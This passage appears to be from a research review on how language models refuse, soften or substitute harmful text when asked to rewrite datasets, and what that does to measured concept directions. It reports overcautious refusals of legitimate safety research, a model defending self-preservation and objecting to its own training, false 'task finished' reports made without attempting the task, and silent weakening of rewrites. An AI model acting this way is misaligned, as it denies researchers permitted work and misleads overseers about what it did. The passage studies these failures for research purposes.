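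With the research-purpose phrase added, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse, but some of its output was incomplete or degraded, which a count of refusals alone would miss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, completed the task. One possible explanation for the refusals is that people also use such phrases as a pretext for harmful requests, so models have learned to associate them with harm, but the experiment didn't test this. It covered only 100 items, one task and one phrase, so it shows that stating a research purpose doesn't always help, but not how often it makes results worse.

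Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a related pattern on a larger scale. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, they placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. The assignments included generating synthetic training data, summarizing experiments and choosing monitors. Some had ordinary aims, such as making a model better at mathematics, while others had safety-related aims, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or to report suspected wrongdoing without good reason.

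Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused the safety-related assignments but refused ordinary ones much less often. GPT-5 and the older Claude Opus 4.1 refused far less often overall. Refusals depended more on the purpose of the research than on whether the model being changed was the assistant itself or another one. When the two newer Claude models refused, they sometimes objected to the aim, for instance by defending a model's self-preservation as valid in some circumstances. They also objected to taking part in their own training and to making sweeping changes without human approval.

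The high refusal rates may partly reflect the test design. Another language model played the user and was instructed to look for misaligned behavior, and it sometimes made a harmless assignment sound suspicious. When Souly and colleagues removed those instructions from the ordinary assignments, Sonnet 4.5 refused less, but the Opus 4.5 preview refused slightly more, so the suspicious framing can't explain all the refusals.

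When the Opus 4.5 preview and Sonnet 4.5 worked unattended in the study and had a tool for reporting that a task was finished, they often used it without attempting the task. A program that rewrites thousands of examples could record these cases as successes, and a search for apologies would miss them.

Souly and colleagues also asked Sonnet 4.5 to help format some text containing descriptions of their test scenarios. The model declined, even though formatting changes text less than rewording does. Its stated reason was that the research involved deception or the measurement of harmful capabilities. The researchers call such cases rare and anecdotal.

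### Refusals by models released in 2026

Developers report that their newer models seldom refuse harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, gives refusal rates for prompts that are sensitive in subject but appropriate to answer, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Through the API, which programs use to send requests to a model, the model refused none of them. On Anthropic's chat website, where a standing safety instruction precedes the prompt, it refused 0.34%. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% through the API and 1.54% on the website. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, that model refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and handles unsafe ones more safely, but the overview gives no numbers.

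It is unclear whether over-refusal rates near zero apply to a dataset maker's request to reword a threat without weakening it, because a model could treat that request as benign or as harmful. When Anthropic tested the model on clearly harmful requests, 94.67% of its responses through the API gave no help with the harm. Anthropic's over-refusal rate also counts only prompts that the model declined to engage with, which is r and not s in the notation of Im and colleagues. A complete answer with a lecture attached would presumably not count as an over-refusal.

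The trend isn't uniform either. In tests of cybersecurity-related coding requests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

The figures in the September system card do not include the effect of the classifiers that screen requests in public use. Anthropic acknowledges that its cybersecurity classifiers still block some benign work. Tests of the earlier Claude Fable 5 give some idea of the effect. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another firm, Artificial Analysis, found that a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered about 8% of its tasks as a fallback.

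With a fallback, a second model rewrites the texts whose subjects looked most dangerous, while the researcher believes that one model rewrote them all. The second model's stylistic habits then correlate with dangerous subjects, and an activation direction computed from the texts may reflect those habits.

Researchers can tell that a request fell back to another model if the provider announces it. The software developer Simon Willison reported that Anthropic initially limited Fable 5's effectiveness, without telling the user, on some requests about developing frontier language models. After an outcry, the company apologized and said that such requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would give a reason for any refusal. Refusal behavior can also change under the same model name. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company retrained a classifier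 to trigger on far fewer benign biology requests than at launch. Reports of a rewriter's refusal rate should therefore give the date as well as the model's name.

Hollinsworth and colleagues provide one of the few detailed counts of blocked requests from safety research, although their task involved reading text rather than rewriting it. To compare against their probes, they had language models read transcripts of agents with and without hidden side tasks and rate how suspicious each step was. They left the monitors accessed through company APIs out of their headline comparison because these blocked too many requests.

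Claude Opus 5.5 refused most often, on 3,434 of 21,720 steps by one agent (16%) and 2,132 of 16,798 steps by another (13%). Claude Haiku 5.5 failed to answer on 2 to 3% of steps because of refusals or blocks, and GPT-6.1 Sol on less than 0.5%. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, refused none. On a second benchmark, GPT-6.1 Sol or its provider declined between 8% and 16% of the steps, and Haiku at most 0.6%. As with Mixtral, the refusal rate depended on the combination of model and material.

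The refusals also fell mostly on the steps that the researchers cared about. For the first agent, Opus 5.5 refused only 4.8% of the 16,896 harmless steps, or about 810. It refused about 2,600 of the other 4,800 steps, more than half, and those include every step after the hidden side task began. Hollinsworth and colleagues could still use the refusals by scoring each one as maximum suspicion, which is reasonable for an alarm. A rewriter that refused in the same pattern would return most of the harmless texts but fewer than half of the harmful ones.

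Refusal rates can fall without rewrites becoming more faithful. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety policy allows instead of choosing between an answer and a refusal. A model trained this way might return a milder passage when asked to reword a lie, where an older model would have refused, and the lower refusal rate would look like an improvement.

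## Rewrites that comply but weaken or replace the content

Some rewrites contain no refusal or warning but still weaken the concept or replace it with another. A dataset maker who counts only refusals will record these rewrites as successes.

### How a text gets softer

When a model softens a text, it doesn't mark the changes, so the clearest list of methods comes from researchers who asked for softening on purpose. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) describes an adjustable scoring system for training language models, which required answers to the same harmful request at several levels of harm. The researchers took pairs of answers from a public dataset and added a softened version of the more harmful answer, along with a refusal. Their softening prompt lists four changes to make throughout the text. The table pairs examples from the prompt, some of them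 condensed, with what each change could do to the roof story.

| Change | Example from the prompt | The roof story afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Make it vague | Posting from a fake account that someone cheated becomes "spreading a rumor about them online" | The seller knew that nobody had ever inspected the roof. He said something reassuring to the buyer. |
| Use a milder means | Pins and needles in a purse become spoiled food | The seller knew that the roof had last passed inspection six years ago. "It passed five years ago," he told the buyer. |
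| Make it implicit | Telling a man his award wasn't impressive becomes "quietly implying his success was mostly luck" | The seller knew that nobody had ever inspected the roof. "Would I sell you a house with a bad roof?" he asked the buyer. |
| Describe instead of instruct | Steps for wearing someone down become a remark that manipulation erodes a relationship | Sellers sometimes misstate a roof's inspection history, which can damage a buyer's trust. |

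Only the second version still contains a knowing falsehood as Hollinsworth and colleagues define it. The vague version includes no specific statement that could be false, the implicit one contains a question instead of a statement, and the descriptive one has no seller.

The second version also shows that a lie's strength and the damage it does are different scales. The seller flatly states something he is certain is false, so the lie is as strong as the original on the scale from *Gradual Lies*. But an error of one year about an old inspection would hardly affect the buyer's decision. The rewrite could therefore stay in a dataset for studying dishonesty, but it has lost most of its value for studying harmful fraud.

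Gaebler and colleagues wrote their softening prompt for advice and instructions. It also tells the model to keep the draft's topic and overall shape, which makes the softening easier to miss on a quick read. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B softened the text directly. GPT-OSS 20B refused, even though the task was to make the text less harmful, so the researchers trained it further on 1,000 answers that Gemma had softened. After that, one of its 1,200 answers was still a refusal.

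A rewrite can also soften just one phrase. *HateBuffer* (2025) describes a tool that replaces offensive expressions with euphemisms to protect content moderators, the people who review reported posts. In one example, "downfall" becomes "embarrassing moment". Because the tool leaves the rest of the sentence alone, the new phrase sometimes fits badly. Readers can at least take the awkwardness as a clue that the text was changed, but a rewriter that rewords the whole sentence can remove that clue.

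### Offensive sentences paraphrased by GPT-4o mini

*What's Taboo for You?* (Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues, 2025) tested how often GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, softens sentences when asked only to paraphrase them. The researchers collected 599 expressions from slang and usage dictionaries, mainly racial, homophobic, transphobic and misogynistic terms of varying offensiveness. For each expression, they took up to 45 sentences from a collection of English web pages, 23,347 in all. The prompt contained only the words "Paraphrase the following sentence" and the sentence itself, with no instruction to soften the tone or keep it.

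GPT-4o mini paraphrased each sentence three times, and only 232 of the 70,041 outputs (0.33%) were direct refusals. That is well below the rates that Im and colleagues found for detoxification, though they used different texts and also counted added warnings. A low refusal rate does not show that the paraphrases kept the offensive content.

Ferrara and colleagues then recruited ten native English speakers with research or teaching experience in linguistics. They drew 1,250 of the original sentences, spread evenly over the expressions, and one paraphrase of each. Two annotators independently placed each sentence in one of four categories, which form a scale:

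1. Formal or polite: respectful or refined language.
2. Informal: casual language that isn't offensive.
3. Derogatory: insulting or demeaning language aimed at a person or group.
4. Taboo: profane or obscene language that people generally find highly offensive.

The annotators did not know which sentences were paraphrases. The researchers ended up with labels for 2,269 of the 2,500 sentences. For each category c they computed the average shift

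Δ_c = average of (level of the paraphrase − c)

over all paraphrases of sentences that started at level c. A derogatory sentence with an informal paraphrase, for example, contributes 2 − 3 = −1.

| Category of the original | Paraphrases in the same category | Average shift (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% | +0.16 (0.46) |
| Informal | 51.8% | −0.38 (0.59) |
| Derogatory | 37.9% | −0.87 (0.90) |
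| Taboo | 15.6% | −1.7 (0.94) |

About half of the taboo sentences (51.6%) became informal, and 58.9% of the derogatory ones became informal or polite. These shares and the average shifts imply that roughly 31% of derogatory sentences became formal or polite, and that about 69% of taboo sentences fell into one of the two inoffensive categories.

Part of this movement could be noise. Annotators disagree, and a sentence at the top of the scale can only move down when somebody labels it a second time. Ferrara and colleagues therefore used Bowker's test, which compares movement in opposite directions. If n_ij is the number of sentences that went from category i to category j, the test adds up

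(n_ij − n_ji)² / (n_ij + n_ji)

over the six pairs of categories. If the paraphrases had been as offensive as the originals, disagreement among annotators would have moved about as many sentences from informal to taboo as from taboo to informal, and the total would have been around 6. It was 138.

The test can't distinguish softening from a general tendency toward formal language, which GPT-4o mini has. By the same calculation as before, it made more than 40% of the informal sentences formal or polite, though they contained nothing offensive. A model that replaces casual words with formal ones will also replace many slurs and swear words. The cause matters when choosing another rewriter, but the researcher loses the offensive wording in either case.

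Ferrara and colleagues print one original with all three of its paraphrases. The original addresses the reader with a homophobic slur, then asks a crudely worded question about the risk of HIV from oral sex. Two paraphrases replace the slur with "individual", and the third begins "Hey there" instead. Only one of the three keeps the crude wording. All three preserve the medical question but lose the hostility, which was in the slur.

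The categories describe how a sentence is worded, so the figures apply to abusive language itself. The rate of loss could be lower or higher for threats.

### Hateful posts that lost their hate or their target

In an earlier study, *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection* (2024), Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues directly tested whether hateful posts stay hateful when a model paraphrases them. They asked Llama-2 Chat 7B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, which are now mainly of historical interest, to paraphrase posts from Twitter, YouTube and Reddit, with no further instructions. Two annotators then examined 3,000 of the paraphrases, 1,000 from each model, half of them from hateful posts and half from non-hateful ones.

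For each of the three models, almost half of the paraphrases had a different label from their originals, and most of these changes were from hateful to not hateful. Because hateful posts made up only half the sample, their labels must have changed at a higher rate than those of the sample as a whole. As a hypothetical example, if 450 of a model's 1,000 paraphrases changed label and 300 of those came from hateful posts, 60% of the 500 hateful posts would have changed to not hateful, compared with an overall change rate of 45%.

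Some of these changes came from refusals. Casula and colleagues counted an output as a prompt failure if the model declined, or if it described the post instead of rewording it, as in "Here [USER] said something racist." They labeled all such outputs as not hateful. Prompt failures made up 14% of Llama's outputs, 11% of Mistral's and 5% of Mixtral's. Even if all of Mixtral's failures had come from hateful posts, they would account for only 50 of its 1,000 outputs, so most of the changed labels must belong to completed paraphrases.

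The comparison is weaker in one respect than the one by Ferrara and colleagues, because the annotators labeled only the paraphrases, which they knew were machine-written, and other people had labeled the originals. Casula and colleagues acknowledge that some apparent changes are disagreements between annotators or mistakes. But random disagreement alone would not explain why so many more labels changed from hateful to not hateful than the other way.

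Many of the posts whose labels changed from harmless to hateful were sarcastic. One writer mocked the idea that it is "barbaric" for brown people to defend their home. In the model's paraphrase, the speaker sincerely calls such people savage. The model kept the topic and most of the vocabulary but lost the irony, which turned a criticism of racism into a racist statement. A researcher who used paraphrases like this as the harmless half of a contrastive pair would have hateful text in both halves.

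More than a third of the paraphrases also no longer mentioned the identity group that the original was about. Mentions of gender, race and sexuality fell heavily, while mentions of religion and disability fell less. Over half of the posts about several identities at once, such as those about black women, mentioned only one or none after paraphrasing.

Casula and colleagues also listed the words most typical of hateful posts, which in the originals were mostly slurs and swear words. In the paraphrases, the lists contained no slurs and instead had words such as "individuals", "person" and "woman". Llama's lists also contained "respectful", "offensive" and "derogatory", probably from outputs in which the model commented on the post. In another rewriting experiment, reported in Casula's doctoral thesis, however, a few slurs remained among the words most typical of abusive text, although the most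 common swear word was gone. Casula suggests that developers had trained the models mainly on the most frequent profanities and targets.

Two paraphrases printed by Casula and colleagues show how much results can vary between posts. One post says that "this dude" needs "a tall glass of STFU". The paraphrase changes this to a "nice, big dose of 'shut the hell up'" and is about as rude. Another post crudely tells somebody to stop their "queer feminist" nonsense. Its paraphrase begins "kindly halt this conduct" and later refers to "unconventional gender identities and feminist ideologies". The objection remains, but formal language has replaced the contempt. A researcher who checked only the first pair would conclude that the rewriter was faithful.

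Neither Ferrara and colleagues nor Casula and colleagues asked the models to preserve the tone, so their results describe default behavior. In contrast, *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of how language models label online comments, has Claude Sonnet reword comments with an instruction to keep the meaning, tone and level of politeness or rudeness exactly the same. Such an instruction is a sensible minimum for anyone who needs offensive text in several wordings, but a model may still fail to follow it.

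### When hostility replaces deceit

A reader who compares the two versions can notice softening, because the rewrite is milder. Substitution can be harder to notice, because the new text may be as nasty as the original. If a rewrite has a scheming character shout instead of scheme, the scene still has a villain, and someone checking that the "harmful" half of the dataset is still harmful would let it through.

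The best-documented case comes from role-play. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models play characters of differing morality. They selected 800 characters from novels and other stories, 200 at each of four levels: moral paragons, flawed but good characters, egoists and villains. Each model received a character's profile and a scene from the story, was told to perform as an expert actor, and wrote the continuation. Another language model compared the performance with the character's listed traits and deducted 1 to 5 points for each inconsistency.

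The average score fell with each moral level, from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the second and third levels, so the models had nearly as much trouble with characters who put their own interests first as with those who set out to hurt others. Neither turning on the models' step-by-step reasoning nor switching the prompt between first and third person helped.

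One scene shows how a model can fail to portray a villain. Maeve, a fairy queen and master manipulator, wants to get into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious and strategic king. In the original story, she takes on other women's shapes to try to seduce him, and he turns her away. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning on, had Maeve drop her polished manner and call Erawan an "arrogant fool", after which he flew into a rage and threatened to send her back in pieces. GLM-4.6, which scored highest on villains, wrote a tense exchange of smiles, hints and probing questions. Both models wrote two wicked characters, but only GLM-4.6 preserved the manipulation.

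Yi and colleagues describe this pattern as a common failure, and the substituted roof story also follows it. They suggest that safety training discourages deceptive language more strongly than general aggression, but they didn't test that explanation or report how many of the performances replaced scheming with anger.

The scores need careful reading as well. Yi and colleagues calculate them as

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1D_m + 0.15T

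where D is the total of the points deducted, D_m is the largest single deduction and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates long dialogues for having more room for mistakes. In the scene above, the rater deducted 4 points from GLM-4.6's Maeve, which gives 5 − 2 − 0.4 = 2.6 before the bonus for speaking turns. Claude's Maeve lost 5 points for giving away valuable information and 3 for her open rage, which gives 5 − 4 − 0.5 = 0.5.

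The average difference between paragons and villains is 0.59, much smaller than the difference between these two performances. A character would lose about as much from one more point of deductions (0.5) or from speaking four fewer times (0.6). The decline is consistent, but it doesn't mean that models usually turn schemers into brawlers. The rater was also a language model, and its scores may reflect a bias about how villains behave.

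Yi and colleagues argue that deceit is especially difficult. In their list of the most penalized villain traits, "Deceitful" had an average penalty of 3.54, second only to "Hypocritical" at 3.55. But the similar trait "Manipulative" had 3.39 and "Cruel" had 3.33, and those averages come from 154 and 181 cases, compared with only 26 for "Deceitful". A bigger problem for the argument is that "Loyal" had a penalty of 3.74 among villains, higher than any of these, although loyalty is hardly something that safety training discourages. That figure comes from only 23 cases, so it may be a fluke, but the result for "Deceitful" could be one too.

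The results for individual characters also don't settle whether models have particular trouble with lying. Four of the five most heavily penalized villains are manipulative, but so are three of the five that the models played best. The trait figures are some evidence that models play unpleasant characters less well than pleasant ones, since negative traits averaged a penalty of 3.41 and positive ones 3.16, but they are much weaker evidence of a special difficulty with lying.

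Role-play also differs from rewriting because the model has to invent the scheme rather than reword one it has been given. A model that can't think of a subtle manipulation might still reword one faithfully. The study therefore shows that substitution happens and what it looks like, but not how often a dataset maker could expect it.

### Lies that come out sounding true

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, studied the rewriting of deceptive text. They started with short personal accounts. Some writers had described events from their own lives, and others had invented theirs based on a summary of someone else's account. A classifier trained on these accounts could tell the true ones from the invented ones with 78% accuracy. The researchers used 262 accounts that it had classified correctly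 with high confidence.

People and a language model, Llama 3.3, then tried to change the classifier's verdict by rewording the accounts while keeping their meaning. Pfründer and colleagues had picked Llama over Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 because it did best in a trial. Llama and each person had up to ten attempts per account and saw the verdict after each attempt. In a separate run, Llama paraphrased each account once, with no mention of truth or deception in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of accounts whose verdict changed.

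| Change of verdict | People, up to ten attempts | Llama, up to ten attempts | Llama, first attempt | Llama, plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented account classified as true | 52.7% | 90.6% | 53.8% | 35.4% |
| True account classified as invented | 52.2% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

People were about equally good at making invented accounts pass as true and true accounts pass as invented. Llama nearly always succeeded at the first task and almost never at the second. The last column matters most for dataset makers because it shows the results of an ordinary paraphrase request. More than a third of the invented accounts read as true after a single rewording by a model that was not asked to disguise them.

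The researchers had chosen only accounts the classifier was confident about, so any change was likely to lower its confidence somewhat. That alone doesn't explain why plain paraphrasing lowered it by 32 percentage points for invented accounts and by about 1 point for true ones.

Differences in wording help explain the result. Theories of lying predict that accounts of real events contain more sensory detail and fewer words about thinking than invented ones. People removed such detail and added words about thinking to make an account sound invented, and did the opposite to make it sound true. Llama added detail and cut words about thinking in both cases. Pfründer and colleagues call this a "truth default". They think the model has no usable picture of how deceptive accounts differ from honest ones, and suggest training for helpfulness and honesty as one possible reason.

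A simpler possibility is that a language model's polished, detailed prose resembles the true human-written accounts the classifier learned from. Llama would then seem to make accounts more honest when it was only writing in its usual style. Pfründer and colleagues reply that Llama was not just rewording, because it fooled the classifier more often when asked to make an account sound true (53.8%) than when asked only to paraphrase (35.4%). This shows that Llama could push an account further toward the truthful style, but not why it failed in the other direction. Testing several classifiers would help, as the researchers say, because this one may have relied on cues that others would not.

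Llama's rewriting removed features of how these accounts were told that might help a reader or a classifier recognize the deception, but it did not soften them in the strict sense. An invented story about a day out is still invented after Llama has reworded it, and raters found that Llama's versions fitted short summaries of the events as well as the originals did. The label "deceptive" therefore stays correct, unlike in the roof example, where the seller switches to a vague reassurance and is no longer lying.

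How much this matters depends on what shows the reader that someone is lying. In the roof story, the narrator states what the seller knows, and a more polished style leaves that sentence in place. A first-person account has no separate narrator to contradict it, so its style may be the only sign of deception. Losing stylistic cues would defeat the purpose of studying how liars talk, but a researcher looking for the concept of lying might welcome the loss, since a direction that tracks those cues is tracking wording.

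### The gap for deceit and misaligned intent

Most measurements of silent change concern offensive language. Ferrara and colleagues measured the wording of sentences about sexuality, race and gender, and Casula and colleagues measured hatred of groups. There is far less evidence on deceit, only a trait score based on 26 role-played cases and a study of accounts whose deceptiveness depended on facts outside the text. The closest measurement of misaligned intent is the low score for egoists, but egoists don't necessarily betray the interests of someone they work for.

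The rates for offensive language may not apply to lies. Many of the documented changes replace a single word, such as a slur with "individual". A seller's lie such as "It passed inspection" contains no such word. It looks harmless unless the reader connects it with what the seller knows, so a rewriter might leave it unchanged, and lies might survive more often than insults. But a rewriter that does make the connection can easily remove the lie by adding "as far as I know" or dropping the sentence about the seller's knowledge, without changing anything else in the story.

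Researchers could measure this loss directly with existing methods. They could take a few hundred short stories in which the narrator makes the lie explicit, have several models paraphrase them, and mix the paraphrases with the originals for annotators who don't know which is which, as Ferrara and colleagues did. The annotators would mark separately whether each text contains the false statement, the speaker's knowledge that it is false, and the intention to mislead. Repeating the process with honest versions of the same stories would show how much of any loss is due to careless paraphrasing in general. For misaligned intent, the annotators would look for the person the speaker works for and the conflict between their goals.

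## What weakened rewrites do to a measured direction

The harm that weakened rewrites do depends on whether a researcher uses them to test a direction or to compute one. A simple model makes the arithmetic easy to follow. It is only an illustration, since real activations are messier. Suppose that the model under study turns each text into the activation

x = b + c·v + s·u + noise

Here b is a baseline common to all texts, v is the concept direction, and c is the concept intensity, which is 1 for a harmful text in its original wording and 0 for a harmless one. The vector u is a direction for the style of refusals and disclaimers, and s is the amount of that style in the text. The noise is everything else that varies between texts.

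The term c·v assumes that activations move along the concept direction in proportion to intensity. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) provides some evidence for this. The researchers computed directions for eight traits in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, had Claude Haiku write 25 system prompts per trait at five requested levels of strength, and projected the prompts' activations onto the directions. The requested level explained 73 to 90% of the variance in the projections for five traits, including toxicity and formality, but only 34% for hallucination, which had the weakest fit and is the trait closest to dishonesty. These figures somewhat overstate the fit, because the researchers picked the layer with the best average fit on these same prompts.

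### When a good probe seems to fail

Suppose a researcher has a perfect probe, whose direction is exactly v, and wants to check that it doesn't depend on wording. A rewriter rewords 100 harmful texts. It keeps 50 at full intensity, softens 45 to 0.4 and refuses 5, which leaves those 5 with an intensity of 0. The mean intensity is

(50 × 1 + 45 × 0.4 + 5 × 0) / 100 = 0.68

The gap between the average scores of the harmful and harmless texts shrinks by 32%. A researcher who assumes that all 100 rewrites kept the concept will make the error of false brittleness, concluding that about a third of the signal came from the original wording.

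The effect on AUROC, the chance that a harmful text outscores a harmless one, also depends on the noise. Suppose that the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, and that the two averages are D standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(D / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The √2 appears because a comparison of two texts includes the noise of both. If D is 2 for the original texts, the AUROC is Φ(1.41), or 0.92. The table gives the perfect probe's AUROC after different kinds of rewriting, with the harmless texts unchanged.

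| Harmful texts after rewriting | Mean intensity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All at full intensity | 1 | 0.92 |
| All at 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 50 at full intensity, 45 at 0.4, 5 refused | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| All at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Half at full intensity, half completely benign | 0.5 | 0.71 |

Removing the concept entirely from half of the texts does more damage than halving its intensity in all of them, although the mean intensity is the same. A text at half intensity still outscores a harmless one 76% of the time. When half of the texts lose the concept, the rate is 71% (last row), the average of 92% for the intact texts and 50% for those with no harm left.

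That row is also a case of a general rule about wrong labels. *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022), which deals with labels scrambled to protect privacy, gives a formula for recovering the true AUROC from the observed one. If a fraction α of the supposedly harmful texts are really harmless, and the labels of the harmless texts are all correct, the formula becomes

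true AUROC = (observed AUROC − α/2) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.5 and an observed value of 0.71, this gives 0.46 / 0.5, or 0.92. A researcher who knows how many rewrites lost the concept could correct the score this way, as long as the failed rewrites score like ordinary harmless texts. The formula doesn't cover rewrites that keep a weaker version of the concept.

The loss is more obvious when the probe uses a fixed cut-off to flag harmful texts. With D = 2 and a cut-off halfway between the two original averages, the probe flags 84% of the original harmful texts. It also flags 84% of the faithful rewrites, but only 42% of the rewrites at an intensity of 0.4 and 16% of the refusals. Overall, it flags 62% of the 100 rewrites.

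### When the rewrites supply the direction

Now suppose that the researcher uses the same 100 rewrites as the harmful halves of contrastive pairs and subtracts the averages. The baseline cancels and, with enough pairs, so does most of the noise. If none of the rewrites contains any refusal style, the result is

d = 0.68v

This direction, d, is shorter than v but points the same way. Their cosine similarity is 1, so it can't reveal that the texts became milder. Both directions also rank texts in the same order, so they have the same AUROC on unaltered texts.

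A related result holds for probes that learn their direction by training. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) cites a 2015 proof that the classifier with the best AUROC on data with some wrong labels also has the best AUROC on clean data. The proof assumes that each mislabeled text looks like an ordinary member of its true class. A fully benign rewrite might meet that condition, but a half-softened one doesn't because it belongs to neither class.

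Shortening the direction still causes practical problems. The cut-off halfway between the averages now lies at an intensity of 0.34 instead of 0.5. If v is two standard deviations long, this raises false alarms on harmless texts from 16% to 25%, while misses on full-strength harmful texts fall from 16% to 9%. Steering becomes weaker, because adding d once moves a harmless activation only 68% of the way to the average harmful one. Estimating the direction with the same accuracy also takes about 2.2 times as many pairs (1 / 0.68²), because noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of texts.

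Softening leaves the angle of the measured direction unchanged only if it weakens every part of the concept equally. Suppose half of the texts are threats and half are fraud, and the directions for threats and fraud are at right angles and equally long. If the rewriter leaves the threats alone but softens the fraud to 0.4 of its original strength, the combined direction turns by 23 degrees toward threats.

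Substitution also rotates the direction. Suppose a rewriter changes 25 of 100 lies into insults, and hostility has a direction w that is perpendicular to the deceit direction v and has the same length. The computed direction is then 0.75v + 0.25w, which is about 18 degrees from v. If the rewriter replaces half of the lies, the angle is 45 degrees, and the "deception" direction contains as much hostility as deceit.

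Disclaimers have a similar effect. Let 25 of the original 100 rewrites have s = 1. These are the 5 refusals and 20 completed rewrites with a disclaimer attached. If u and v are at right angles and equally long, then

d = 0.68v + 0.25u

The tangent of the angle between d and v is 0.25 / 0.68, so the direction turns by about 20 degrees. Softening increases the turn, since the same amount of disclaimer style would turn a full-strength direction by only 14 degrees. Deleting the 5 refusals reduces the turn to 16 degrees but introduces survivor bias.

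A turn of 20 degrees can matter a great deal for some texts, even though it corresponds to a high cosine similarity of 0.94. If u and v are both two standard deviations long, a probe with this direction and a halfway cut-off flags 23% of ordinary harmless texts but 49% of harmless texts that contain a disclaimer. The style is unlikely to cancel out, because a safety-tuned rewriter will probably add it mostly to the harmful half of each pair.

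The amount of style that enters the average also depends on which tokens the researcher reads. Most language models process text from left to right, so a disclaimer at the end can't change the activations of the tokens before it. A researcher who reads only the final token picks up the disclaimer's full effect. Averaging over all tokens dilutes that effect, but *Position* points out that it can also obscure a lie that takes up a small part of a long answer. Reading only the passage's own tokens excludes a disclaimer at the end, but a disclaimer at the start can still influence them.

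Filtering out bad examples only partly helps. Before computing their trait directions, Karny and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate how strongly each response expressed the trait, from 0 to 100, and kept responses for the positive half only if they scored above 50. This removes refusals, but a response rated 55 counts as much toward the direction as one rated 95. The researchers warn that refusals left fewer examples of the safety-relevant traits and may have made the directions for those traits less faithful.

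### Is refusal style a separate direction?

The figure of 20 degrees assumes a single style direction at right angles to the concept. Published work on refusal supports parts of this assumption. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports only weak cosine similarity between directions for harmfulness and directions that separate successful attacks on a model from failed ones. This suggests that a model's representation of the harm in a request is partly separate from that of its own refusal. The paper doesn't directly test how a model represents the style of a disclaimer in text it reads.

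Common methods can mix harm and refusal even when nobody has rewritten anything. Researchers often compute a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average activation of harmless prompts from that of harmful prompts, which is also how one might compute a harmfulness direction. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by comparing harmful prompts that a model refused with harmful prompts that it answered. It also computes a second direction by comparing refusals that include an explanation and a safe alternative with refusals that don't. Because this second direction might still contain some refusal, the method subtracts its overlap with the first. This second direction is probably the closest published counterpart to a disclaimer direction, since both involve added explanation, although in a partial refusal the explanation accompanies a completed rewrite.

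There is also more than one kind of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for eleven types, such as refusing to help with crime, declining to give professional advice and saying that a request is incomplete. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly at right angles. Steering along any of them produced similar refusal rates but different wording. Some directions produced moral judgments or professional disclaimers, while others produced short expressions of confusion.

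Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, tools that break an activation into simpler features, to find out why. The refusal types shared a small core of features but also had specialized ones, such as legal disclaimers.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a larger common part using closely matched prompts. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, each set on a single topic. In each set, one prompt called for a refusal on safety grounds, one called for a refusal because the model couldn't know the answer, and the other two were their harmless and answerable counterparts. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. If each direction is scaled to length 1, the common part has length 0.92 to 0.95 and the part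 specific to one kind of refusal has length 0.32 to 0.39.

Varying the disclaimers won't cancel out their effect. Suppose the 25 affected rewrites are split evenly between two styles, both at right angles to v, with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to each other. The direction still turns by 18 degrees, compared with 20 for a single style.

Subtracting one known refusal direction may not remove the contamination from a measured direction. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of finding refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. The first contrasts harmful prompts with harmless ones. The second contrasts refusing and agreeing answers to the same harmless question, which is closer to a dataset where some texts contain refusal wording. One direction was enough to control refusals triggered by safety training. But directions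 from the first contrast didn't fully cover refusal in general, and even five directions from the second failed to control it reliably. A researcher who checks for contamination against a published safety-refusal direction could therefore miss disclaimer wording.

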